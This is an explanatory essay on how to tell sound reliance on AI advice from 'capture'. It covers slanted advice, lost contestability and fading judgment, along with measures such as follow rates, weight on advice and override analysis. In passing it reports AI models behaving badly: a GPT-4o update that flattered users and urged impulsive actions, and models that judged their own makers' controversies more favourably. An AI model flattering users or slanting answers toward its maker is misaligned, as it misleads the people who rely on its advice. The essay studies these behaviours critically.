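# Dependence or capture: how to tell whether reliance on AI advice has gone wrong

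## What separates dependence from capture

AI advice is a recommendation from a computer system to a person, who then makes the decision. Doctors receive it on diagnoses, banks on loans, and public officials on claims and licences. People who use it every day come to depend on it. Dependence improves decisions when the adviser is sound, but it can also leave an office serving somebody else's interest or unable to correct its own mistakes. This is called capture, a term from the study of government regulators.

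Marta Lind, an invented official, decides disability claims for a regional benefits office. An AI system reads each file and recommends that she grant or refuse the claim. Last quarter she decided 400 claims and agreed with the system on 388 of them, so her follow rate (the share of decisions that agree with the recommendation) was 97%. Working alone, she would have decided 85% of the claims correctly and made 60 errors, 30 of them wrongful refusals and 30 wrongful grants.

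Two very different offices could produce that 97%. In one, the system errs in 16 of the 400 files, wrongly granting eight claims and wrongly refusing eight. Lind overrides it 12 times, correcting six errors of each kind. In the other office, the system errs in 40 files, and 36 of those errors are refusals of people who qualify for the benefit. Lind again overrides it 12 times, but only six of her overrides correct a wrongful refusal, and the other six turn a correct grant into a refusal.

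| | Lind alone | Even-handed system | System that leans to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | none given | 388 of 400 | 388 of 400 |
| Errors in the advice | none given | 16 | 40 |
| Wrongful refusals in the end | 30 | 2 | 36 |
| Wrongful grants in the end | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| All errors in the end | 60 | 4 | 40 |

Lind makes a third fewer mistakes with the leaning system than she would alone, so a manager who looked only at overall accuracy would be satisfied. But more people lose money they are legally owed than if the office had never bought the system.

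### Definitions and signs

Dependence means regularly basing decisions on an adviser's word, so that those decisions would be harder or worse without it. Lind depends on her system in both offices. Dependence is accurate when the advice is right more often than the person's own judgment and has no slant. Slant is error that consistently leans in one direction or towards one party's interest.

Capture is dependence together with evidence of at least one of three problems: slanted advice, reduced contestability or lost independent judgment. Each can occur without the others. Contestability means that people can, in practice, learn the basis of a decision, challenge it and get it reversed in time. Independent judgment is the ability to reach a sound view without the advice and to recognise when the advice is wrong.

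A hospital's prescribing system, for instance, might recommend one manufacturer's expensive drug when a cheap one would work as well. The doctors could choose well without the system, and patients can get a second opinion within a week. But the advice is still slanted, and because no single prescription looks odd, the doctors' skill and the second opinions may not reveal the pattern.

Contestability can fail even when the advice is excellent. Imagine a fisheries office whose system allots licences accurately and evenly, and whose staff could do the work by hand. But its refusal letters give only a code number, and an appeal takes fourteen months, longer than the fishing season.

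Or imagine a city that uses software with a very good record to approve building plans. Builders get full reasons for each decision and can appeal a refusal to an outside engineer the same month. But the staff who could check a load calculation by hand have retired, and their successors have never done one. If the software started approving unsafe plans, nobody in the office would know.

### Regulators and the industries they regulate

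In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He predicted that the commission supervising the railroads would incline more to "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. The political scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein took up his remark in the 1950s. In 1971 the economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form, a theory that industries acquire regulation and benefit from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that Olney's letter is evidence of what a lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, not of what the commission did. Stigler thought researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects, by looking at who gained. Carpenter and Moss answer with the economist Roger Noll's remark that every regulation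 redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

Their own definition is narrower. Regulation is captured, in their sense, when it turns consistently or repeatedly from the public interest towards the interest of the regulated industry, and does so through the industry's own intent and action. Whoever alleges capture therefore has three things to show:

- what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
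- a shift in policy away from that standard and towards the industry;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither benefit nor motive alone proves capture. An industry may also gain from bureaucratic drift, coincidence, a mistake, or a rule that serves everybody. Carpenter and Moss's standard is hard to meet. They think the closest American case to a full demonstration is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the airline business, but even there they find proof of the industry's action and intent elusive. They accept that their standard may miss some real cases, but judge that false alarms are far more common.

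They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak when the special interest reduces the value of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. It is strong when the public would do better to abolish the rules or replace them entirely. Moss and Carpenter call capture "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional" in the book's conclusion, and Lind's office fits both parts of that description. The leaning system is weakly captured if we count total errors, since there are 40 instead of 60, but strongly captured if we count wrongful refusals, since there are 36 instead of 30.

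That is one reason the demand for a stated public interest applies in full to AI advice. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed. For Lind, the law that defines who qualifies for the benefit supplies most of that statement, although it may not settle how many wrongful grants are as bad as one wrongful refusal. The demand for a shift also applies, with an adjustment. A regulator's policy can be compared with its past policy, but an AI adviser may be new, so the comparison has to be with another adviser or with unaided staff.

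### Slant that nobody intended

Intent is harder to carry over, though the evidence for it is sometimes plain. The US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, a press release of January 2020, concerns Practice Fusion, which sold patient-record software to doctors. Practice Fusion admitted that it solicited and received kickbacks from an opioid maker. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an on-screen alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department financed the payment and contributed to the alert's design. The evidence for the shift is weaker by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts, but the press release contains no estimate of how many they would have written anyway.

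On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they seemed to want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions in ways the company had not intended. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, the kind users give with a thumbs-up button. A company's account of its own intentions is not the best evidence, but the quick withdrawal is consistent with it. The update slanted answers towards whatever each user already believed, so the slant had no single beneficiary.

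In other cases outsiders cannot tell why a model is slanted. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 unfavourable news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker's controversies more favourably than those of other companies, while models from Alibaba, Meta and Google did not. Developers may have intended this behaviour or caused it accidentally through another training choice, or the models may have developed it as a goal of their own. The results do not show which explanation is correct. A slant can also disfavour the maker. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models estimated the probability that large language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when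 the social media post it was considering tagged Google, its maker.

Capture by AI advice does not require intent, because the origin of the slant makes no difference to the claimant whom Lind wrongly turns down. Intent still matters for blame, for whether laws against kickbacks apply, and for the choice of remedy, since retraining a model will not stop a seller from taking bribes. Carpenter and Moss's standard relies on proof of intent to rule out coincidence and honest error. Without that proof, a tester must instead show that the slant recurs across many cases, runs in a direction the tester named beforehand, and exceeds the slant of a comparable adviser.

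The older literature describes a similar loss of independent judgment. In Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak writes about cultural capture, in which regulators deal with an industry so often that they begin to think like the people in it and struggle to imagine another approach, perhaps without realizing it. Carpenter and Moss count even this as capture only if the firms deliberately worked to bring it about. An office that has used one AI adviser for ten years could lose its independent judgment in the same way without anyone trying to cause it.

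In writing about AI, "capture" can also mean the influence of AI companies over the governments that are supposed to regulate them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of such influence, including lobbying and the revolving door, and counts 249 instances in 100 news articles. The paper uses "epistemic capture" for the industry's hold on academic research and the press, whereas Wihbey uses the same phrase for AI systems shaping what the public comes to know, which is closer to capture by advice. Regulatory capture and capture by advice can each occur without the other. Lind's office, for example, can suffer from slanted advice even if no lobbyist is involved. The two overlap when a regulator asks a model about the company that made it. Finke and Casper asked DeepSeek's model whether a news report was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, and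 it answered that it was not. They chose to print that answer because it was unusually favourable, so it shows that this can happen, but not that it is typical.

### Whether a better source should replace one's own judgment

The loss of independent judgment is the most disputed sign, because some philosophers see nothing wrong with handing over one's judgment to a source that is more often right. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, holds that the fact that an authority believes something should replace a person's own reasons on the matter, rather than just being added to them. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) calls this view preemptionism, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines its extension to AI systems with a strong track record.

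The main argument for always following the adviser is about track records. Suppose that Lind's adviser is right 96% of the time and Lind 85%, and that their errors are independent. Over 1,000 grant-or-refuse cases, they will disagree about 178 times. The adviser will be right in 144 of these disagreements (0.96 × 0.15 × 1,000) and Lind in 34 (0.04 × 0.85 × 1,000). So when she overrides the adviser, she has roughly a one in five chance of being right. Each override on a hunch lowers her expected accuracy, so she does better to follow the adviser every time than to override it even occasionally.

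The calculation assumes that Lind cannot tell one disagreement from another, but often she can. If she knows that a hospital letter never reached the file, this disagreement is no longer a random draw from the 178. Jäger argues more generally that authorities are not omniscient and that a layperson may have good reasons the authority lacks. If Lind could pick out all 34 cases where she is right, she would reach 99.4%, which is better than either party alone. Preemptionists reply that a real authority has usually considered the layperson's reasons already, so adding them would count them twice. That may well be true of an experienced doctor. For an AI system, it depends on what was in the file, which sometimes only Lind knows.

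A further problem is how people choose their authorities. Jennifer Lackey objects that someone whose thinking was shaped by a corrupt community will sincerely choose corrupt authorities and defer to them. Hexsel, who defends a restricted version of preemptionism, argues that it need not leave people vulnerable to predatory authorities. Jäger observes that the objection no longer applies if an authority must, by definition, really be in a superior position. That protects the theory, but Lind still has to find out whether her system is an authority in that sense. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that any AI system can be an expert in the full sense, however accurate its predictions.

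Lange takes a middle position, in which the user defers by default except in four situations: the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. An official who obeyed this rule might well show a follow rate of 97%, but she would need enough judgment of her own to notice the exceptions.

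Opponents of full deference go further and hold that people who cannot check an adviser are worse off even while the adviser is right. One version of the argument comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as the absence of unaccountable power. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) uses Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave does as he likes but is unfree, because the master could interfere at will and with impunity. An office that cannot check its AI adviser is in a similar position with whoever controls the adviser's next software update, even if every update so far has been an improvement.

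Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives this thought a mathematical form. A person's power is the best outcome they can guarantee whatever the adviser recommends, or in symbols

W = max over the person's policies, min over the adviser's messages, of V,

where V is the value of the outcome to that person. Oberman proves that W never rises, and may fall, as the share of behaviour that follows the advice goes up. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, and that the person's fallback plan makes no use of the advice. His example is a driver who stops checking the directions because they are usually right, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route. Because W concerns the worst possible adviser, it measures exposure to harm and gives no indication of how likely the harm is.

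As Hamilton reports, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram reply that an algorithm has no will and so cannot be anybody's master. They add that rule by algorithm may even reduce domination, because it removes the official's mood, hunger and pride from the decision. Hamilton answers that they concede the essential point by accepting what amounts to a requirement of contestability. They agree that the people who run an algorithm must themselves be under citizens' influence, so that those affected can challenge its decisions and the algorithm does not just transmit its creators' will.

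A more everyday reply is that everyone already relies on doctors and engineers they cannot check. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers the same objection for science, which has always depended on trust in other people's understanding. It answers that scientists stake their reputations and face sanctions from their peers, which AI systems currently do not, and that human checks remain necessary as long as nobody can confirm an AI system's reliability and aims without relying on AI. This argument would no longer hold if independent confirmation became possible.

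Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that skipping evaluation is itself the harm, even when the answers are accurate. A preemptionist will ask what the person has lost if the answer was right. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) contains a better response because it appeals only to the quality of decisions. Suppose Lind starts a case at even odds. Reading the whole file would take her to 95% confidence, and that gain of 45 points is worth an hour of her time. If a sound recommendation takes her to 85% before she opens the file, reading it would add only ten points, so she reasonably leaves it closed. Informative advice has lowered the expected accuracy of her decision from 95% to 85%. She has saved an hour and may be better off by her own reckoning, but the claimant is not. The follow rate would not reveal this,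 so the paper recommends tracking what people look up as well as what they decide.

The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. The track-record argument works only for a source with a known record, and someone has to establish that record without relying on the source. So even a preemptionist has reason to worry when a whole profession loses the ability to check. The two sides do disagree about a single official, and anyone who concludes that she has been captured only because she has lost her own judgment should acknowledge that some philosophers would call her deference rational.

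### Stating the claim so that evidence could refute it

"The AI has captured the benefits office" is not yet a claim that anyone could test. Carpenter and Moss ask for accounts of the public interest that are defeasible, meaning open to being shown false, and the same discipline suits the whole allegation. Before collecting any evidence, the investigator should write down:

- who depends: the assessors who decide disability claims in Lind's office, and not "the agency";
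- on what advice: the grant-or-refuse recommendations of one version of the system, since an update may remove a slant or add one;
- compared with which alternative adviser: a panel of experienced assessors who read the same files unaided. If the panel leans towards refusal just as strongly, the system has passed on an old bias and has not created a new one;
- to whose benefit: the agency, which saves money on each refusal. Noll's warning applies here, because an investigator who waits for the results before naming a beneficiary will always find one;
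- which result would count against the claim.

For Lind's office, the claim might then be that wrongful refusals make up a larger share of the system's errors on disability claims than of the panel's, and that this saves the agency money. The claim fails if reviewers who do not know what the system recommended recheck a random sample of files and find that the share is no larger.

The sample has to contain enough errors to distinguish bias from chance. If an even-handed system made 16 errors, they would still split 11 to 5 or more unevenly about one time in five, so a review of that size could neither support nor refute the claim.

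Allegations about the other signs take the same form, though there may be no beneficiary. An allegation that decisions had become harder to contest would fail if claimants whom the office had wrongly refused could learn the reason, appeal and receive their money before their rent was due. An allegation that assessors had lost their judgment would fail if Lind and her colleagues, with the system switched off, decided claims as well as comparable assessors who had never used it, and could still spot its bad recommendations once it was back on.

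## Measuring whether people follow advice when they should

Most offices that use AI advice can already calculate the follow rate, which researchers often call the agreement fraction, because their software logs each recommendation beside the final decision. Lind's follow rate was the same with the even-handed system as with the leaning one, so it did not distinguish the two systems.

A decision can match the advice without having been influenced by it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail, and a risk score recommends one or the other. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared hearings where the judge saw the recommendation with hearings where the judge did not. Decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw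 it and 69.9% of the time when the judge did not, so showing it raised the match rate by only 5.6 percentage points.

### Recording a first answer

One way to tell whether advice influenced people or they already agreed with it is to ask what they think before they see it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants answered a question alone, then read a language model's advice and answered again.

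When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Lind thinks a claimant needs 40 hours of home care a month. The system advises 60, and she settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 hours that separated her from the advice, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. If she had moved away from the advice, from 40 to 25, the weight would be −0.75. Some papers print the formula with absolute values, which would give 0.75 in this case too, as if she had moved toward the advice.

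The formula does not include the true answer, so it cannot show whether Lind was right to move to 55. If the claimant needs 42 hours, the move was a mistake. The best weight to give the system's advice depends on how accurate Lind and the system each are. If neither estimates too high or too low on average, and their errors are independent, the best weight is the variance of her errors divided by the sum of both variances. If her estimates typically miss by ten hours and the system's by five, that is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8.

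For a yes-or-no decision, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and it has no value when the first answer already matches the advice. Researchers therefore count how often people who first disagreed with the advice changed their answer to match it. They call this the switch fraction. It has the same weakness, since a switch may be for the better or the worse. Two further rates take the correct answer into account:

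- The correct-switch rate covers cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the person changed to the right answer.
- The correct-stay rate covers cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer.

Researchers call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both measures exclude cases where the person's first answer matched the advice, because those cases give no clear sign of reliance, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains.

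Suppose Lind had written down her own answer to all 400 files before reading the advice. With the even-handed system, her first answer was right on 12 of the 16 files where the system erred, and she kept all 12 answers. Her first answer was wrong on 56 of the other files, and she corrected all 56. With the leaning system, her first answer was right on 30 of the 40 files where the system erred, but she kept only six of those answers. Her first answer was wrong on 50 of the other files, and she corrected 44.

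| | Even-handed system | System that leans to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | 388 of 400 (97%) | 388 of 400 (97%) |
| Switch fraction | 56 of 68 (82%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Correct-switch rate | 56 of 56 (100%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Correct-stay rate | 12 of 12 (100%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

Only the correct-stay rate clearly distinguishes the two offices. It is also the hardest to estimate, because a good system rarely gives wrong advice. Even a score of 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as 78%. One remedy, covered in a later section, is to plant known errors among the real recommendations.

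Experiments suggest that people find it hard to reject wrong advice, and that explanations do little to help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations did raise the overall share of appropriate choices, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a similar result from an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations affected how often people correctly switched to the advice but had no significant effect on how often they correctly kept their own answer.

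People can also ignore advice when it would have helped, even if they usually agree with the AI. In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four diagnostic studies. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases. But in the study of MRI scans, where agreement was high, the odds that a clinician kept a wrong first answer despite correct advice were almost seven times the odds of switching to the correct answer.

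Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions don't include asking people for a first answer before they see the AI's advice, and that people who give one may anchor on what they wrote down. An office can limit these problems by asking for first answers in only a random sample of files and checking whether final decisions in that sample differ from the rest.

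### When overriding pays

Without first answers, an office can still find out whether its staff improve on the AI. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. An officer overrides it 60 times, 20 times where it was wrong and 40 times where it was right. Each override of wrong advice adds a correct decision, and each override of right advice removes one. Schoeffer and colleagues' definitions give the general rule:

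correct final decisions = correct recommendations + correct overrides − wrong overrides

The officer ends with 950 + 20 − 40 = 930 correct decisions. She would have done better by following the system every time.

Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them reverse wrong advice. If p is the share that do, each override changes the expected number of correct decisions by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The officer's share is one third, so the officer's overrides lower expected accuracy.

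That is a poor result from someone with real skill. Only 5% of the recommendations were wrong, so 60 random overrides would have corrected about three errors and overturned 57 correct recommendations, leaving 896 correct decisions. She found errors more than six times as often as chance would, but that was not enough with a system this accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a person can beat a system of accuracy a only by following it in more than 2a − 1 of cases, which is 90% here. The officer followed it in 94%, so she could have beaten it by choosing her overrides better.

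An office can check this by finding the right answers to only the 60 cases that the officer overrode, rather than all 1,000. If her overrides were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 40 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

The average can also hide a useful kind of override. Suppose the officer's notes show that 15 of her overrides were based on a document the system never received, and 12 of those were correct. The other 45 were based on a general impression, and eight were correct. If she had made only the first 15, she would have been right in 950 + 12 − 3 = 959 cases. The sensible instruction is then to override only when a document is missing, which resembles Lange's exception for reasons the system did not consider.

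If there are more than two possible answers, the threshold is higher, because a person can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose wrongly. If she finds the right answer only half the time when she rejects a wrong recommendation, at least two thirds of the recommendations she overrides must be wrong for her to break even.

Unequal stakes can move the threshold much further. Let G be the gain from correcting a wrong recommendation and L the loss from spoiling a right one. An override then pays when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or

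p > L / (L + G).

Suppose a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful grant. Changing a recommended refusal to a grant prevents five units of harm if the advice was wrong and causes one if it was right, so these overrides reduce total harm when the advice was wrong in more than one in six of them. Changing a recommended grant to a refusal prevents one unit if the advice was wrong and causes five if it was right, so these overrides reduce total harm only when the advice was wrong in more than five in six of them.

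The officer's record now depends on which way she overrides. If all 60 overrides turned refusals into grants, she prevented 100 units of harm and caused 40, so she did more good than harm even though she lowered the office's accuracy. If all 60 turned grants into refusals, she prevented 20 and caused 200. This assessment depends on the factor of five, which can't be measured. An investigator should fix the factor before counting, because one chosen afterwards can make almost any record of overrides look good.

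### Too many overrides, or the wrong ones

An officer who loses accuracy by overriding the AI may be doing it too often, or in the wrong cases. The usual definition of appropriate reliance, following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, does not separate these faults. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, note that it can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow its advice too little. But when researchers count individual mistakes, they may find that most came from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that people follow its advice too much.

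Guo and colleagues compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information: the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's recommendation. This imaginary figure also knows how likely each answer is to be right in a case of that kind, and chooses the better one. Four scores matter:

- the baseline, R₀, is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always keeping the first answer;
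- the benchmark, R, is what the rational decision-maker achieves by choosing case by case;
- the constrained benchmark, Rₘ, is what the rational decision-maker achieves when forced to follow the AI as often as the real person does in cases of disagreement;
- B is the real person's score.

The shortfall from the benchmark then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

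Reliance loss comes from following the AI too much or too little. Discrimination loss comes from failing to tell when the AI is the better guide and when the person is. Both losses are divided by the most anyone could gain by combining the two sources.

In the officer's case, suppose that her first answers differed from the AI's in 100 of the 1,000 files. In 30 of the 100, she had a document that the AI lacked, and her first answer was right in 24. In the other 70, her first answer was right in 14. Always following the AI gives 950 correct decisions and always keeping her own answer gives 926, so the baseline is 950. The rational decision-maker overrides the AI only in the 30 files with a missing document, which gains 24 correct decisions and loses six, for a total of 968.

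If forced to override the AI 60 times, as the officer did, the rational decision-maker would override it in those 30 files and in 30 of the others, where six overrides would be right and 24 wrong. That would bring the score back to 950. The officer scored 930. She fell 38 correct decisions short of the benchmark, 18 because she overrode too often and 20 because she overrode in the wrong files. Dividing each number by the 18 correct decisions that the combination could have gained gives a reliance loss of 1.0 and a discrimination loss of about 1.1.

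By this standard, the officer relies on the AI too little. She sided with it in 40 of the 100 disagreements, and the rational decision-maker would have done so in 70. Yet she followed the AI in 94% of all cases and accepted 30 of its 50 wrong recommendations, which would count as over-reliance under the conventional definition. In 12 of those 30, she had first given the same wrong answer herself, so she had no disagreement to act on.

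The distinction affects what an office should do. Someone who overrides the system too often may only need to know how accurate it is, while someone who overrides it in the wrong files needs help recognising where it fails, perhaps through a notice when it has not received a document. Guo and colleagues admit that in practice a remedy for one fault will probably affect the other.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants working with the AI did better than either did alone, but adding explanations brought no further gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people relied on it more than they should have,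 but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained little from their answers. People who fail to improve on the AI in such a setting have not necessarily relied on it badly, since they may have had almost nothing to add. This may be common, since *ComplLLM* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) therefore first examines whether each party's decisions contain information that the other has not used.

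In the third experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Participants who gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's came closer to the right level of reliance, but were slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. So asking people for their own estimate first can change the behaviour an investigator wants to measure.

The benchmark is harder to calculate than the officer's example suggests. If every file is unique, a computer searching for the best choice in each one will find the right answer with hindsight, which sets the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues calculated this high benchmark, then grouped similar cases to get a more cautious one, and reached the same conclusions with both. An office could do something similar by sorting disagreements into a few kinds chosen in advance. The framework also assumes that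 the final decision is either the AI's answer or the person's, so it does not fit Lind's compromise of 55 hours.

Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' measure ignores whether people reject wrong advice. That is a fair criticism of the reliance level alone, but not of the whole framework, because B falls each time a person gives up a better first answer for a wrong recommendation.

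### Deciding some cases without the advice

The first answer someone gives, a few minutes before seeing the advice, does not show how they would have decided if no advice had been coming. A randomised trial does, because it assigns recommendations to cases by chance. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran such a trial in Dane County and first analysed it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes it as the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions.

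The Public Safety Assessment, the risk score in the trial, is simple by current standards. It uses an arrestee's age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases. In about half of them, the judge saw the recommendation. The arrestees did not know whether the judge had seen it, so it could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

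Researchers have trouble knowing which decisions were correct. If a judge releases someone who then misses court, the mistake is visible, but nobody can observe the mistake of demanding bail from someone who would have come back anyway. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions determine which outcomes researchers see. Benefits offices have the same difficulty when a person they wrongly refuse never appeals.

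Randomisation solves part of this problem. In a hypothetical trial, each group has 1,000 arrestees, of whom an unknown number, N, would return to court if released. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 750, and 150 of them miss court. The other 600 return, so the judge has wrongly demanded bail from N − 600 people. The total number of errors is N − 600 + 150, or N − 450. With the recommendation, the judge releases 740 and 130 miss court, so the total is N − 610 + 130, or N − 480. Because the groups were formed at random, N is the same in both apart from sampling error, so we can tell that the recommendation prevented 30 errors without knowing either total.

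In the real trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0), but the misclassification rate stayed the same. Following the score in every case would have produced a significantly higher error rate than the judge's for missed court dates and new violent crime, whether or not the judge saw the recommendation. It would also have tended to require bail from too many people who would have caused no trouble. Because the judge made fewer errors on those two measures, more than half of the judge's departures from the score must have been improvements. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but that analysis dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

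*Triage Score* (2026) uses a second trial, in Utah, to compare a judge alone, a judge with the score, and the score alone. The researchers had everything the judges saw, including the written statements that police file to justify an arrest. This lets them estimate what would have happened under other decisions, provided that nothing outside the file influenced both the decision and the outcome. Having the whole file makes that assumption more plausible, but randomising the advice does not guarantee it.

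When researchers can't run a trial, they compare decisions before and after an office adopts a tool, or use the fact that courts assign cases to judges at random. *Man and machine* describes how Victoria Angelova and colleagues used random assignment to study when judges override an algorithm. Before-and-after comparisons are weaker because staff, caseloads and rules may change at the same time as the software.

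An office that wants to run its own trial faces two practical problems. First, it would need about 2,200 cases in each of two separate groups, with a reliable answer to every case, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 95% to 93%. Second, people learn from the advice. If Lind sees the system's advice in the morning and decides unaided in the afternoon, she may apply what she learned from it to the afternoon's files. The two groups of cases will then look more alike than they should. Assigning whole weeks or whole teams to work without the advice reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent comparisons.

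### Measures that disagree

Anyone comparing their own office with published rates of over-reliance will find that the term has several meanings. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and sorted them by what they measured. Ten measured whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, whatever they had thought before. Ten used the correct-switch and correct-stay rates. Two tracked whether the AI's influence was helpful or harmful.

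Different ways of measuring reliance can give conflicting labels and rates for the same behavior. Correcting a wrong first answer after good advice is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. With the even-handed system, Lind accepted four of 16 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 25%. But she had made the same four mistakes before seeing the advice, so her rate is zero if we count only cases where her first answer differed from the advice.

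The evidence is also thin on long-term professional use, which an investigator most needs to understand. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven experiments used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis found little work on how reliance develops over time. Crowd workers' brief use of an unfamiliar tool is weak evidence about an assessor who has used one for five years. The review also advises against surveying trust instead of measuring reliance, since people may report high trust in a system that merely agrees with them.

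All the measures so far require a recommendation and a moment of decision. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, argue that exchanges with a language model often have neither. If Lind asks a chatbot to summarise a medical file, then asks two further questions and refuses the claim, there may be no recommendation to compare with her refusal. The summary may still have led her to refuse by leaving out a symptom. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by whether users achieved what they needed, along with other evidence, such as whether they opened the sources.

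*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the work a person hands over to AI. Software records the screen, mouse and keyboard and divides the session into steps. A language model then estimates how an average user would have completed each AI-assisted step alone. If the real session took n steps and the estimated session without AI took m, the score is (m − n) / m. Someone who took 12 steps to finish a task that would have taken 20 without AI has a score of 0.4.

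Padmakumar and colleagues tested the offloading score on 40 freelance programmers, giving half of them one hour for a task and the other half four hours. Earlier research suggests that people rely on tools more when they are short of time, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The offloading score was higher in that group, at 0.451 against 0.308. Other measures, including the share of code that came from the AI and the programmers' own reports of mental effort, showed no significant difference.

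This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The share of AI code was almost three times as high in the hurried group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance and might have reached it with more participants. The score also depends on a model's estimate of the steps an average worker would take, although human raters found over 85% of a sample of those steps plausible.

A high score also doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Programmers with higher scores tended to understand their finished code slightly less well, with a correlation of −0.145. The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded a cluster of people with high scores and good understanding, but they identified that cluster after seeing the results. Five of the 11 people in the cluster said they had used the AI for features they did not know how to build. The researchers conclude that judging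 reliance inappropriate requires a separate measure of outcome in addition to the score. For Lind, that outcome might be whether she can explain a refusal to the claimant without reopening the chat.

### Slanted advice and fading ability

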